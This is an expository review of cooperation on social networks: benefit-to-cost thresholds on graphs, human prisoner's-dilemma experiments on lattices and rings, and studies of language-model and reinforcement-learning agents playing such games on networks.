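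As on dense regular graphs, a negative ratio means that selection never favours cooperation but can favour spite. Allen and colleagues calculated the ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals, and only 71 per cent had a positive one. Of the 112 possible connected networks of six individuals, 43 have a positive ratio, 65 a negative one and four an infinite one. Some of these six-member networks have the same set of neighbour counts but different ratios, so neighbour counts alone are not enough to predict the threshold.

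### A low threshold with a weak effect

A lower critical ratio does not always mean a better chance for cooperators. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns that the ratio tells only part of the story when comparing two structures. The fixation probability of Allen and colleagues shows why:

ρ_C = 1/N + (w/2N) × [b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂]

The critical ratio marks where the bracket changes sign but doesn't determine the size of the effect, which depends on how long the times are. In networks of 1,000 individuals with b = 3 and c = 1, the bracket is about 1 for two joined stars and −254 for a regular graph with k = 4, so only the stars favour cooperation. When b rises to 6, the bracket is about 7 for the stars and 490 for the regular graph. With w = 0.0001, a lone cooperator is then 0.035 per cent more likely than a neutral newcomer to take over the stars,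 and 2.45 per cent more likely to take over the regular graph.

The stars have such a small effect because nearly everyone in a star soon descends from the same hub. Cooperators and defectors are therefore neighbours only briefly, so payoffs have little time to influence the outcome.

### What inequality does when payoffs are averaged

For many networks, the critical ratio is close to the average number of neighbours that a random neighbour has. This is higher than the ordinary average because well-connected individuals are the neighbours of many others. Suppose 90 per cent of a large population have three neighbours, 10 per cent have 13, and the links are otherwise random. Individuals then have four neighbours on average, but a random neighbour has 6.25. Cooperation therefore needs a ratio of about 6.25, compared with 4 if everyone had four neighbours. Allen and colleagues caution that the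 critical ratio for an individual network can differ considerably from this estimate.

*Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls it the conventional view that inequality hinders cooperation under death–birth updating. Santos and Pacheco found the opposite, but their 2005 simulations used summed payoffs, strong selection, a direct comparison between neighbours and a game in which S equals P. The newer results use averaged payoffs, weak selection, death–birth updating and the donation game.

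Wang and colleagues also reverse the effect of inequality by giving each link a weight of 1 divided by the product of the two individuals' numbers of neighbours. In the example, a link between two individuals with three neighbours each has a weight of 1/9, and a link between two with 13 each has a weight of 1/169. Individuals with few neighbours then interact mostly with each other, like the close partners that lowered the threshold on regular graphs. With these weights, unequal networks needed a lower benefit-to-cost ratio than equal ones. The researchers tested the weights on 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones.

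Other recent models make cooperation possible on a star by changing the game. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* sometimes replaces the donation game with a snowdrift game, which makes the star's critical ratio finite instead of infinite. Yu, Sheng and Wang (2026), in *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, let cooperators punish defectors at random. If punishment is mild, occurs half the time and does not lower the punishers' payoffs, their formula gives a critical ratio of about 30 for a large star when the hub is indifferent to risk, and 15 when it is as risk-averse as possible. The leaves' attitudes to risk do not matter, because only the hub's place has more than one candidate to fill it. Defectors win on a star in every prisoner's dilemma, so these models can help cooperation only by reducing the gain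 from defecting or the loss from cooperating.

### When players often change strategy at random

The exact results so far assume that strategies spread only by copying or reproduction, but people also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to what their neighbours earn. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* analyses the case where such random changes are frequent. On each turn, a player switches strategy at random with probability μ, and otherwise compares its summed payoff with that of a random neighbour.

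If random changes dominate, clusters break up as soon as they form. On a regular graph, each neighbour then cooperates with probability one half, whatever the player's own strategy. Consider a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. They play each other, and each plays k − 1 others:

cooperator: S + (k − 1)(R + S)/2

defector: T + (k − 1)(T + P)/2

The cooperator earns more only if

(R − P)/(T − S) > (k + 1)/(k − 1)

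The right side is always greater than 1, but in a prisoner's dilemma the left side is always less than 1, because T is greater than R and S is less than P. So cooperation never meets the condition. In the donation game, the cooperator's disadvantage is c + b/k per game, the same as in the earlier comparison of rivals who play each other without clustering.

For unequal networks under weak selection, the paper replaces k with the average of the mean number of neighbours and the mean number of neighbours that a neighbour has. In the example with three and 13 neighbours, this average is 5.125, which lowers the right side from 1.67 to 1.48. Inequality therefore makes the condition easier to meet, but a prisoner's dilemma still never meets it. Having more neighbours also lowers the right side, which comes closest to 1 in a large well-mixed population. A sparse network is therefore worse for cooperation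 than a well-mixed population when random changes are frequent.

Stronger selection did not make cooperation succeed on unequal networks at any intensity tested, but the more unequal networks could favour it when random changes were rare. The main comparison used μ = 0.9, so payoffs played no part in nine out of ten decisions. That is an extreme value, but the authors argue that factors other than neighbours' payoffs drive much of human behaviour.

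## Experiments with people on fixed and reshuffled networks

The models so far specify how strategies spread. In an experiment, people decide how to respond to their neighbours, and the researchers choose only the network, the payoffs and what players see on the screen. Typically, volunteers play many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money at computers. In each round, a player chooses one action to use with all k neighbours.

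Experiments usually compare a fixed network with a reshuffled one, in which players still have k neighbours at a time but the computer assigns new ones at random every round. Reshuffling breaks up clusters of cooperators, as in a well-mixed population, and also stops players from rewarding or punishing the same neighbour in the next round. If a fixed network produces more cooperation, the cause could therefore be clustering, reciprocity or both.

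### A lattice and an unequal network

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports what was then the largest experiment of this kind, with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a heterogeneous network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector playing a cooperator earned 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing, so S equals P, as in Nowak and May's game.

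Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 rounds with reshuffled ones. On both fixed networks, cooperation began at about 60 per cent, quickly fell to about 40 and then drifted down to about 30. In the reshuffled rounds it was low from the start. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues report the averages over all rounds and use them as a benchmark for language models in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026).

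| Network | Fixed neighbours | Reshuffled neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Heterogeneous | 40.5% | 32.2% |

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues concluded that a fixed network has little effect on human cooperation, and that it makes no difference whether some people have many more neighbours than others. They limited these conclusions to people, and expected different results when players can choose their own partners.

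People cooperated less on the lattice than the theory predicts. For these payoffs and four neighbours, Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation gives a stable mixture with 83 per cent cooperators under death–birth updating and 45 per cent under imitation updating. The theory also predicts that cooperators slowly disappear in a well-mixed population, but about 30 per cent of choices in the reshuffled rounds were cooperative.

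The result for the heterogeneous network is less surprising than the paper suggests. Hubs help cooperation in Santos and Pacheco's model because their total payoffs are so large. In this experiment, participants saw each neighbour's payoff rescaled to the viewer's number of neighbours, so a hub did not look richer than anyone else. Simulations with averaged payoffs also show little advantage for heterogeneous networks.

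Cooperation on the two networks may also have differed more than the paper reports. In its statistical test, the players' cooperation rates were indistinguishable, but the sample means listed for that test are about 0.037, a tenth of the players' actual averages. The test seems to have compared the heights of the bars in two histograms instead of the players' rates. The gap between the averages, 36.8 and 40.5 per cent, is about four standard errors if each player is treated as an independent observation. However, players on a network influence each other, and with only one network of each type, it is impossible to tell whether the structure caused the gap.

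### The order of the conditions

Participants always played with fixed neighbours first, so they had 51 rounds to become disillusioned before the reshuffling began. The average for the fixed networks also includes the cooperative opening rounds, which the reshuffled control lacks. Both differences make the fixed networks look better than they would in a fair comparison.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), shows how much this can matter. It used the same payoffs, in euro cents, with 169 engineering students on a lattice with eight neighbours each. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with reshuffled neighbours and 58 with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation started above 50 per cent and declined for about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20 per cent while neighbours were reshuffled. When neighbours became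 fixed again, it rose to 32 per cent but soon fell back to about the level of the reshuffled rounds.

The rise shows that people saw some benefit in cooperating with partners they would meet again. But most of the change between the first two parts did not reverse. The number of players who always or mostly defected rose from 41 to 74 when reshuffling began, and was still 69 after it ended. If reshuffling had been the main cause, most of that increase should have disappeared. Some of the eight-point difference in the larger experiment is therefore probably due to the order of the parts.

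Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, avoided the problem by using different people in each condition. Groups of 16 played 25 rounds on a small square lattice, where each person had four neighbours. The neighbours stayed fixed in 15 groups and were reshuffled in ten. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, compared the two conditions and found no significant difference in how much people cooperated at the start or how fast cooperation declined. Median earnings were also close, at 15.4 and 15.0 euros.

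Twenty-five rounds may be too few for clusters to form. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, simulated a similar game in which players also interact with themselves, and payoffs recovered only after about 40 rounds. They recommended at least 60 rounds. The two Spanish experiments had up to 58 rounds with fixed neighbours, and cooperation did not recover in either.

### Do people copy successful neighbours?

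In most models, clusters grow because players copy neighbours who earn more. The 2010 experiment by Grujić and colleagues gave little evidence that people do this. Over 70 per cent of choices matched the previous action of the highest-scoring neighbour, but with only two possible actions, many matches occur by chance. The researchers found about as many matches when they randomly rearranged the players on the lattice and kept each player's sequence of choices. They also simulated players who always copy their highest-scoring neighbour. In these simulations, cooperation either vanished or became almost universal, and never settled at the level observed in the experiment.

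The figure was about 75 per cent in the data of Traulsen and colleagues. Defectors almost always had the highest score, so anyone who defected appeared to be copying the best neighbour. After correcting for chance, Grujić and colleagues found slightly more copying than expected, and people were more likely to switch when a neighbour using the other strategy had earned much more. But people also often switched when all their neighbours were using the same strategy as they were, which cannot happen under a copying rule. In simulations, this random switching was enough to remove any advantage of the lattice. Without random switching, players who copied the best neighbour formed clusters, and the lattice increased cooperation.

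People also responded to how many of their neighbours had cooperated, and the response depended on whether they had just cooperated themselves. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. The following chances of cooperating in the next round come from lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to the choices on their lattice.

| Player's last action | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
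|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Defected | 35% | 20% |

People who had cooperated were more likely to continue if their neighbours had also cooperated. Those who had defected were less likely to return to cooperating when their neighbours were cooperative, perhaps because they were profiting from those neighbours. On the heterogeneous network, this second effect was close to zero.

If everyone follows this rule but meets random others instead of fixed neighbours, cooperation settles at about 37 per cent, almost exactly the average on the fixed lattice. The agreement is partly built in, because the rule's probabilities come from the same data. Still, the rule ignores payoffs, so a cluster of cooperators cannot spread by earning more than the defectors around it. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the payoff differences players saw did not predict their next action.

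Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested the role of payoffs more directly. They had 144 people play 50 rounds in groups of 16, on a lattice where each person had four neighbours. In five groups, players saw their neighbours' actions and earnings; in the other four, they saw only the actions. In both conditions, cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent within ten rounds. But people who could see payoffs were more likely to switch when a neighbour was earning much more than they were. This did not help cooperation, since defectors earned more on average. An analysis treating every decision as independent found that seeing payoffs lowered the odds of cooperating by about 28 per cent, but participants' overall cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

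So the evidence supports neither the claim that people ignore payoffs nor simple copying. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) models moody conditional cooperators who adjust how strongly they react to their neighbours. It compares different rules for this adjustment, and only reinforcement learning, in which players do more of what has worked well for them, reproduces all the experimental results. Players who learn this way need to know only their own payoffs.

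### Rings with different benefits

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had failed because the benefit of cooperating was too small. They arranged people in a ring and linked each person to the nearest one, two or three players on either side. They used a donation game in which a cooperator gave up c = 10 points per neighbour and each neighbour received b points. Players saw what their neighbours did and earned.

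In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played in a laboratory, in 13 sessions of about eight people. Each student had two neighbours, b/c was 6, and the game lasted 50 rounds. On the fixed ring, cooperation stayed high, with no significant decline. When neighbours were reshuffled, cooperation fell and was significantly lower in the second half of the game (P = 0.039).

The second experiment took place online with 1,163 people, in 48 sessions of about 24 people and 15 rounds each. The number of neighbours (k) and b/c were each 2, 4 or 6, giving nine combinations. The three combinations with b/c greater than k also had reshuffled controls.

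| Condition | Combinations (b/c, k) | Cooperation in the second half | Clustering of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, b/c below or equal to k | (2, 2), (2, 4), (2, 6), (4, 4), (4, 6), (6, 6) | Declined | Not significantly above zero |
| Fixed, b/c above k | (4, 2), (6, 2), (6, 4) | No significant trend | Significantly above zero |
| Reshuffled, b/c above k | (4, 2), (6, 2), (6, 4) | Declined | Significantly lower than on the fixed rings |

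The measure of clustering is the average share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours minus the average share among a defector's neighbours. It rose within the first few rounds when b/c was greater than k. Under that condition, defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators, although they did in the other treatments. Grujić and Lenaerts took these results to mean that 45 to 60 per cent of people should cooperate when b/c exceeds k.

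The results support the rule b/c > k, but not very precisely. In the last round, cooperation was higher when b/c was above k than when the two were equal (P = 0.034), but did not differ significantly between treatments where b/c equaled k and those where it was below k. Because a higher b/c makes cooperation more attractive on any network, the researchers also controlled for the ratio. The difference remained significant, but only just (P = 0.047). "Stable" here means no significant trend over seven rounds, which is a short time, although the laboratory experiment found the same over 50 rounds.

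Of the three combinations above the threshold, b/c = 6 with four neighbours had the most cooperation in the last round, and b/c = 6 with two neighbours had the least. If cooperation increased with distance above the threshold, b/c = 6 with two neighbours should have had the most. With four sessions per combination, this ordering could be due to chance.

### Whether the benefit-to-cost ratio explains the disagreement

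Many earlier experiments did not use donation games, so Rand and colleagues replaced b/c with a more general ratio:

Q* = (T + R − S − P)/(T + P − R − S)

In a donation game, Q* equals b/c. In the Spanish experiments, where the payoffs were 7, 0, 10 and 0, it is 17/3, or about 5.7. Cooperation requires Q* > k, which is the large-population condition for ρ_C > ρ_D in games with synergy. Most earlier experiments did not meet this condition.

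But groups in experiments are often small, so the table uses the exact finite-population threshold for death–birth updating, which is higher than k. The experimental papers do not make this correction. The table includes an experiment from *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues, 2018), in which students in China played 50 rounds on a ring with two neighbours each.

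| Experiment | People per network | k | b/c or Q* | Required ratio | More cooperation with fixed neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7.0 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | Only at first |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Slightly, but fixed always came first |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | Yes |
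| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Yes, with all three combinations pooled |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes, with all three combinations pooled |
| Li and colleagues | about 37 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | Yes, much more |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7.0 | No reshuffled control |

For the experiment in the last row, Grujić and Lenaerts chose a donation game with b/c = 5 and four neighbours to satisfy b/c > k. Cooperation still fell to between 30 and 40 per cent, and they concluded that the rule may need revision. But the corrected rule requires a ratio above 7 for their population of 16, so their result does not contradict the theory. Rand and colleagues used b/c = 6 with the same number of neighbours, which put their larger groups just above the corrected threshold for their size.

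Two results do not fit. In the first, cooperation declined on the lattice of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues even though the benefit-to-cost ratio was well above the required value. Rand and colleagues object that there was only one lattice and that high-school students may experiment more than older people. Both objections are reasonable, but a different update rule could also explain the decline. Imitation updating requires a ratio above 6 with four neighbours, slightly more than the 5.7 in this experiment. Imitation would not explain the results of Rand and colleagues, though, because only one of their three successful combinations, b/c = 6 with two neighbours, clearly meets its condition.

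The ring of Li and colleagues is the opposite case. Players cooperated in 38 per cent of rounds at the median with fixed neighbours and in 4 per cent with reshuffled ones. After the first ten rounds, cooperation on the fixed ring even rose slowly, and the people who cooperated more also earned more. The paper presents this as confirmation that the benefit must be greater than the cost of cooperating with all neighbours. Its payoffs are R = 2, S = −2, T = 4 and P = 0, which make a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2. The ratio is therefore 2, equal to the number of neighbours and not above it. In the online experiment of Rand and colleagues, this combination was among those in which cooperation declined. With four neighbours and the same payoffs, Li and colleagues found a median of only 9 per cent. (Letting players punish each other did not raise cooperation on either ring, and with two neighbours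 it lowered their payoffs.)

A low ratio also does not fully explain the 2010 result of Grujić and colleagues. In their game S equals P, so a Q* below k means only that defectors are more likely than cooperators to take over, whereas in a donation game it means that cooperators should die out. For eight neighbours and these payoffs, the equation for death–birth updating predicts a stable mixture with 33 per cent cooperators, compared with none in a well-mixed population. In the experiment, cooperation ended up at about the same level with and without fixed neighbours.

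Random changes of strategy could explain some of these failures, because they raise the required ratio. In the online experiment of Rand and colleagues, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 14.1 per cent of the time when b/c was at or below k, but only 5.1 per cent of the time when it was above. They calculate that a rate of 5.1 per cent raises the required ratio to 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four, and their successful treatments still exceeded these values. However, the calculation leaves out the higher rate at which defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation, which was 17.4 per cent in the same treatments.

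### Repeated play with the same partners

People with fixed neighbours play a repeated game, and repetition can support cooperation without any network. Suppose that r of a player's k neighbours cooperate only as long as the player does. Cooperating in every round then costs ck and brings back rb, so apart from the delay before neighbours respond, it pays if

b/c > k/r

If only one neighbour responds like this, the condition is b/c > k, as in the theory of clustering. If all of them do, b/c > 1 is enough. When neighbours are reshuffled, r is zero and a player never gains by cooperating. Reciprocity can therefore produce the pattern that Rand and colleagues found, including its dependence on the number of neighbours.

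Rand and colleagues argue that repetition alone cannot explain their results, since cooperation declined in their other treatments and in earlier experiments, where partners were also fixed. This rules out the idea that fixed partners always sustain cooperation, but not reciprocity that works only when the benefit is large enough. They mention a similar possibility. When b/c is above k, a single cooperating neighbour covers a player's whole cost, so people who cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would also follow the rule.

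The clusters do not answer the question either, because neighbours who reciprocate tend to cooperate together or defect together, and this alone makes the measure of clustering positive. Reciprocity also gives people with cooperative neighbours a reason not to defect, which could explain why they rarely switched to defection when b/c was above k.

The results from Li and colleagues' ring network fit reciprocity better than the theory of clustering. With two neighbours and b/c = 2, clustering should not quite be enough to sustain cooperation. Reciprocity is enough if both neighbours respond, and two neighbours are easy to keep track of.

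Evidence on individual decisions is mixed. In the 2010 experiment by Grujić and colleagues, people who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more neighbours had cooperated, but only when neighbours were fixed. With reshuffled neighbours, the pattern reversed. Grujić and colleagues therefore interpret moody conditional cooperation as direct reciprocity. In the data of Traulsen and colleagues, however, people reacted the same way in both conditions, even though those with reshuffled neighbours were about to meet different people, so they were not reciprocating towards particular partners. One difference is that everyone in the Grujić experiment had played with fixed neighbours before the reshuffled condition, so the change was easy to notice.

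Having to choose one action for all neighbours also makes reciprocity harder on a network, because a player cannot punish a defector without hurting the neighbours who cooperate. *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma experiments* compares games between pairs with games on networks. When pairs stayed together, 51 per cent of participants earned nearly the same as their partners, compared with 23 per cent when partners changed. In the network games, participants tended to defect whatever their neighbours did. This suggests that reciprocity is weaker on networks, but not that it is absent when players have only two neighbours and the benefit of cooperation is high.

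*Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* proposes a model in which reciprocity replaces copying. It points out that copying a more successful neighbour makes little sense when that neighbour has different neighbours, especially on a network where some people have many more neighbours than others. The model shows that reciprocity could produce a network's effect on cooperation, but not that it did so in the experiments.

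To separate the two explanations, researchers can keep partners fixed in every condition and change only how the neighbourhoods connect. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, did this with groups of 24 people, each with five fixed neighbours. The networks ranged from separate cliques, in which everyone was linked to everyone else, to random links. The structure had no significant effect on average contributions. But according to Rand and colleagues, the effective benefit-to-cost ratio was only 2.67, well below the number of neighbours, so the theory did not predict much cooperation on any of these networks. Repeating the comparison with a ratio above the number of neighbours would be a better test. If separate cliques then sustained as much cooperation as a connected ring, repeated play would be enough to explain it.

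## Experiments with language models and learning agents

Researchers have also tested artificial agents on the kinds of networks used in experiments with people. Most of these agents are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to written prompts. In each round, the agent receives a prompt describing what its neighbours did and replies with a choice. Fixed neighbours have had less consistent effects on these agents than on people, and few of the experiments include a well-mixed baseline.

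### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a ring

Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues. They used eight agents for the longer games and 25 for the 15-round games, and ran each condition five times.

In the well-mixed comparison, eight agents each played two partners chosen at random every round, with b/c = 6. An agent had only two partners at a time but could meet any of the others, so this is a reasonable baseline. People cooperate more on the fixed ring under these conditions, but GPT-4 cooperated more with random partners. GPT-3.5 failed to sustain cooperation on the fixed ring, and its cooperation rose and fell every other round.

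In the games with 25 agents, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the number of neighbours or the benefit. GPT-4 cooperated often with two neighbours and much less with more, especially when b/c was no higher than k. The paper concludes that the models do not adjust to the network, but GPT-4's behaviour roughly resembles the rule b/c > k. The up-front cost could explain this without clustering, since the prompt set it at 10 points per neighbour, or 60 points for cooperating with six neighbours. Defectors also earned more than cooperators in every network condition, even when b/c was above k, so cooperators were not gaining enough from each other to make up for the cost.

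Han and colleagues also gave single agents four neighbours whose behaviour they controlled. When all four cooperated, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude mostly cooperated too. When three of the four defected, both almost stopped. GPT-3.5 and another model, Mixtral, stayed near or below one half throughout. (The paper's discussion contradicts this and names Mixtral, not Claude, as the other model that responded to defectors.)

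The prompt began "Pretend you are a human playing a prisoner's dilemma game", so the experiment measured how well the models imitated people, not how they would play for themselves. Both models are also long out of date. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. If they also defect with random partners, they would not repeat GPT-4's high cooperation in the well-mixed condition, and a fixed network could not lower cooperation below the well-mixed level. Network experiments published in 2026 still used models such as GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5, which are well behind the strongest models of that year.

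### Nine models on the networks from Spain

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the networks and payoffs of the large Spanish experiment. They first ran nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the lattice of 625 players. Cooperation differed widely between models, and undoing part of a model's safety training also changed how much it cooperated. They then chose a version of Llama 4 for the remaining tests because its average cooperation was closest to that of people. Its rough agreement with people on the lattice therefore results partly from this choice.

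| Network | Llama 4, fixed | Llama 4, reshuffled | Effect of fixed neighbours | Same effect in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 29.1% | 23.8% | +5.3 points | +7.6 points |
| Heterogeneous | 31.4% | 36.1% | −4.7 points | +8.3 points |

With fixed neighbours, the agents cooperated more on the lattice but less on the heterogeneous network, whereas people cooperated more on both. The figures seem to come from one run per condition, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The baselines also differ, because reshuffling gives every agent the same chance of meeting every other only on the lattice. On the heterogeneous network, hubs keep up to 16 partners after reshuffling, so other agents meet them more often and the population is not truly well mixed.

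The agents resembled people less as individuals than they did on average. On the fixed lattice, the standard deviation of cooperation rates was 17.0 percentage points among people and 6.9 among agents. If every agent had cooperated at random with a probability of 29.1 per cent in each of the 51 rounds, the standard deviation would have been 6.4 points, only slightly less than the observed value. The paper suggests that chance could also explain most of the variation among people on the lattice, but the same calculation for people gives a standard deviation of only 6.8 points.

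The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. On the lattice, cooperative neighbours made Llama 4 agents more likely to return to cooperation after defecting, but made people less likely to do so. After a cooperative move, the agents' chance of cooperating again typically differed from that of people by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced this difference to about 25 points.

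To make the game harder to recognise, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two choices green and brown. They also told the agents that their neighbours were human, and report that this substantially changed the results. The agents might cooperate more or less often if told they were playing against copies of themselves.

### Comparing networks without a well-mixed baseline

Other experiments compare networks only with each other, so they cannot show whether any network helps relative to a well-mixed population. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) gave each of 50 agents one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The agents all ran on a small Llama model and, unlike the people in most network experiments, could treat each neighbour differently.

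Qiu compared a regular network with a scale-free one and two small-world networks. A small-world network starts as a ring in which each agent is linked to its nearest few neighbours, and some links are then moved at random to create shortcuts. The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated, and how often two neighbours of the same agent were also linked to each other.

| Network | Mutual cooperation, 20 rounds | Mutual cooperation, 100 rounds | Neighbours who are linked |
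|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, k = 4 | 47.8% | 52.1% | 9% |
| Small-world, 10% of links moved | 45.6% | 45.6% | 34% |
| Small-world, 50% of links moved | 36.7% | 44.4% | 14% |
| Scale-free | 42.0% | 46.9% | 26% |

According to the paper, clustering protects cooperators on the regular network, while shortcuts let defectors exploit distant clusters. Its measurements don't support this explanation. The regular network had the least clustering, and its average distances were shorter than those in the small-world network with 10 per cent of links moved. It was apparently a random regular graph, whereas the explanation requires a tightly clustered lattice.

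Personality affected cooperation more than the network did. In games between pairs, agents with a "feeling" personality cooperated 76 per cent of the time and those with a "thinking" personality 22 per cent. On the scale-free network, giving the five best-connected agents a cooperative personality raised mutual cooperation from 44 to 68 per cent, and giving them a competitive one lowered it to 28 per cent. Changing a hub's personality here directly changes its behaviour on all of its many links, whereas hubs help in Santos and Pacheco's model because they earn more and others copy them.

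Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, let eight agents add and remove links over 16 rounds. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. In groups that mixed four different models, overall cooperation was 66 per cent when the starting network was a small world, 70 per cent when it was scale-free and 76 per cent when it was random.

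The paper attributes the result to the randomness of the links, but the starting networks also differed in density. Agents had on average 6.25 neighbours out of a possible seven in the small world, and only 2.5 in the random network. Each agent started with a dollar and had to defect once it could no longer pay to cooperate. A cooperator with six defecting neighbours would run out of money after three rounds, while one with two would last ten. The small world was close to a complete graph, so the results may show that sparse networks help, but partly because agents with many neighbours go broke sooner. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than the network. Cooperation was 65 per cent with neutral instructions and 93 per cent with instructions to maximise society's wealth.

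### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Reinforcement learners start without the habits that language models have from their training, and repeat whatever has earned them more. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) put 32 such learners on 300 different networks, with b/c = 5. In each game, an agent played a random neighbour and knew only that neighbour's previous move.

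Agents defected less on sparse networks. On random networks where each possible link existed with a probability above 0.2 (more than about six neighbours on average), most runs ended in complete mutual defection. The densest of these networks were nearly complete graphs, so they approximate a well-mixed population, which the study did not test separately. On scale-free networks where the average distance between agents was more than three links, mutual defection never exceeded 60 per cent of games.

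Son and colleagues attribute the effect to retaliation. Against a partner who copies the agent's previous move, always cooperating earns a total of 20 units and always defecting earns −19.5, if each future reward counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before. The two strategies do equally well if that figure drops to 20 per cent, the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b. An agent with many neighbours keeps meeting partners with different strategies, so it has less chance to learn that cooperating with a retaliator is worthwhile. Adding neighbours therefore has a similar effect to making the agent care less about the future. This supports the idea that reciprocity can make sparse networks help cooperation, even if nobody copies a successful neighbour.

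The number of neighbours cannot fully explain the level of cooperation. On small-world networks, mutual defection rose as more links were moved, even though the average number of neighbours stayed at four. Son and colleagues attribute this to shorter distances across the network, which let defection spread faster. But moving links also breaks up groups of mutual neighbours, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

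Cooperation could also survive without a sparse network. When the learners could choose their partners on a complete graph, mutual cooperation became common in most settings. It fell below 30 per cent when agents knew their partner's identity but only one of that partner's past moves. In that case, defectors only had to learn to exploit the partner they chose, while cooperators had to learn to retaliate against many partners.

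### Networks that control what agents see

In a network game, neighbours both affect each other's payoffs and learn from each other. Ilami and Heydari (2026) separated these two effects in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. Ten copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5, contributed to one shared pool, and the network determined only whose past contributions each agent could see. In each of 20 rounds, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the pool by five and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned half a token to its contributor and five in total to the group.

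The paper reports total earnings, with early rounds counting more. These figures imply the following average contributions.

| Who sees whom | Observation links | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|
| No one sees anyone | 0 | 66% |
| A few highly connected agents | 40 | 61% |
| Everyone has equally many links | 40 | 60% |
| Links spread across the group | 40 | 53% |
| Two clusters joined by a bridge | 40 | 35% |
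| Everyone sees everyone | 90 | 29% |

Among the networks with 40 links, the clustered one did worst. Ilami and Heydari found that agents shifted their own contributions towards those they could see, and argue that this entrenches free-riding inside each cluster. They present this as the reverse of the evolutionary result, in which clusters protect cooperators.

The effect of clustering, however, depends on the baseline. The clustered network did worse than a well-mixed network with the same number of links, but slightly better than a complete one. The second difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Payoffs were fully mixed in every condition because all ten agents shared one pool.

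The shared pool also weakens the claim of a reversal. On a graph where neighbours help only each other, a cluster of cooperators keeps much of what it produces. In this experiment, each contribution benefited everyone equally, including free-riders in the other cluster. The lowest contributor always earned the most, so copying higher earners would also have spread free-riding. The experiment shows that clustered observation can reinforce bad habits but does not test whether clustered interaction protects cooperation.

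### When success does not spread

The rule b/c > k assumes that cooperators and defectors compete for places on the graph. Most experiments with language models have no such competition. An agent that earns little stays in the game, and nothing makes agents adopt the strategies of higher earners. Ilami and Heydari did not show agents what others had earned.

In Qiu's regular network, the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 correspond to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.3 in the generalised form that Rand and colleagues used. Each agent had four neighbours, and at that ratio selection would favour defectors. But about half the links stayed cooperative, because agents kept their assigned personalities however low their payoffs were.

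A simple model shows how little a network may matter to such agents. Suppose each one cooperates with probability p + qs, where s is the share of its neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. On a regular graph, the average of s over all agents is just the share of cooperators in the population, x, whoever is next to whom. Cooperation then settles where x = p + qx, or

x = p/(1 − q)

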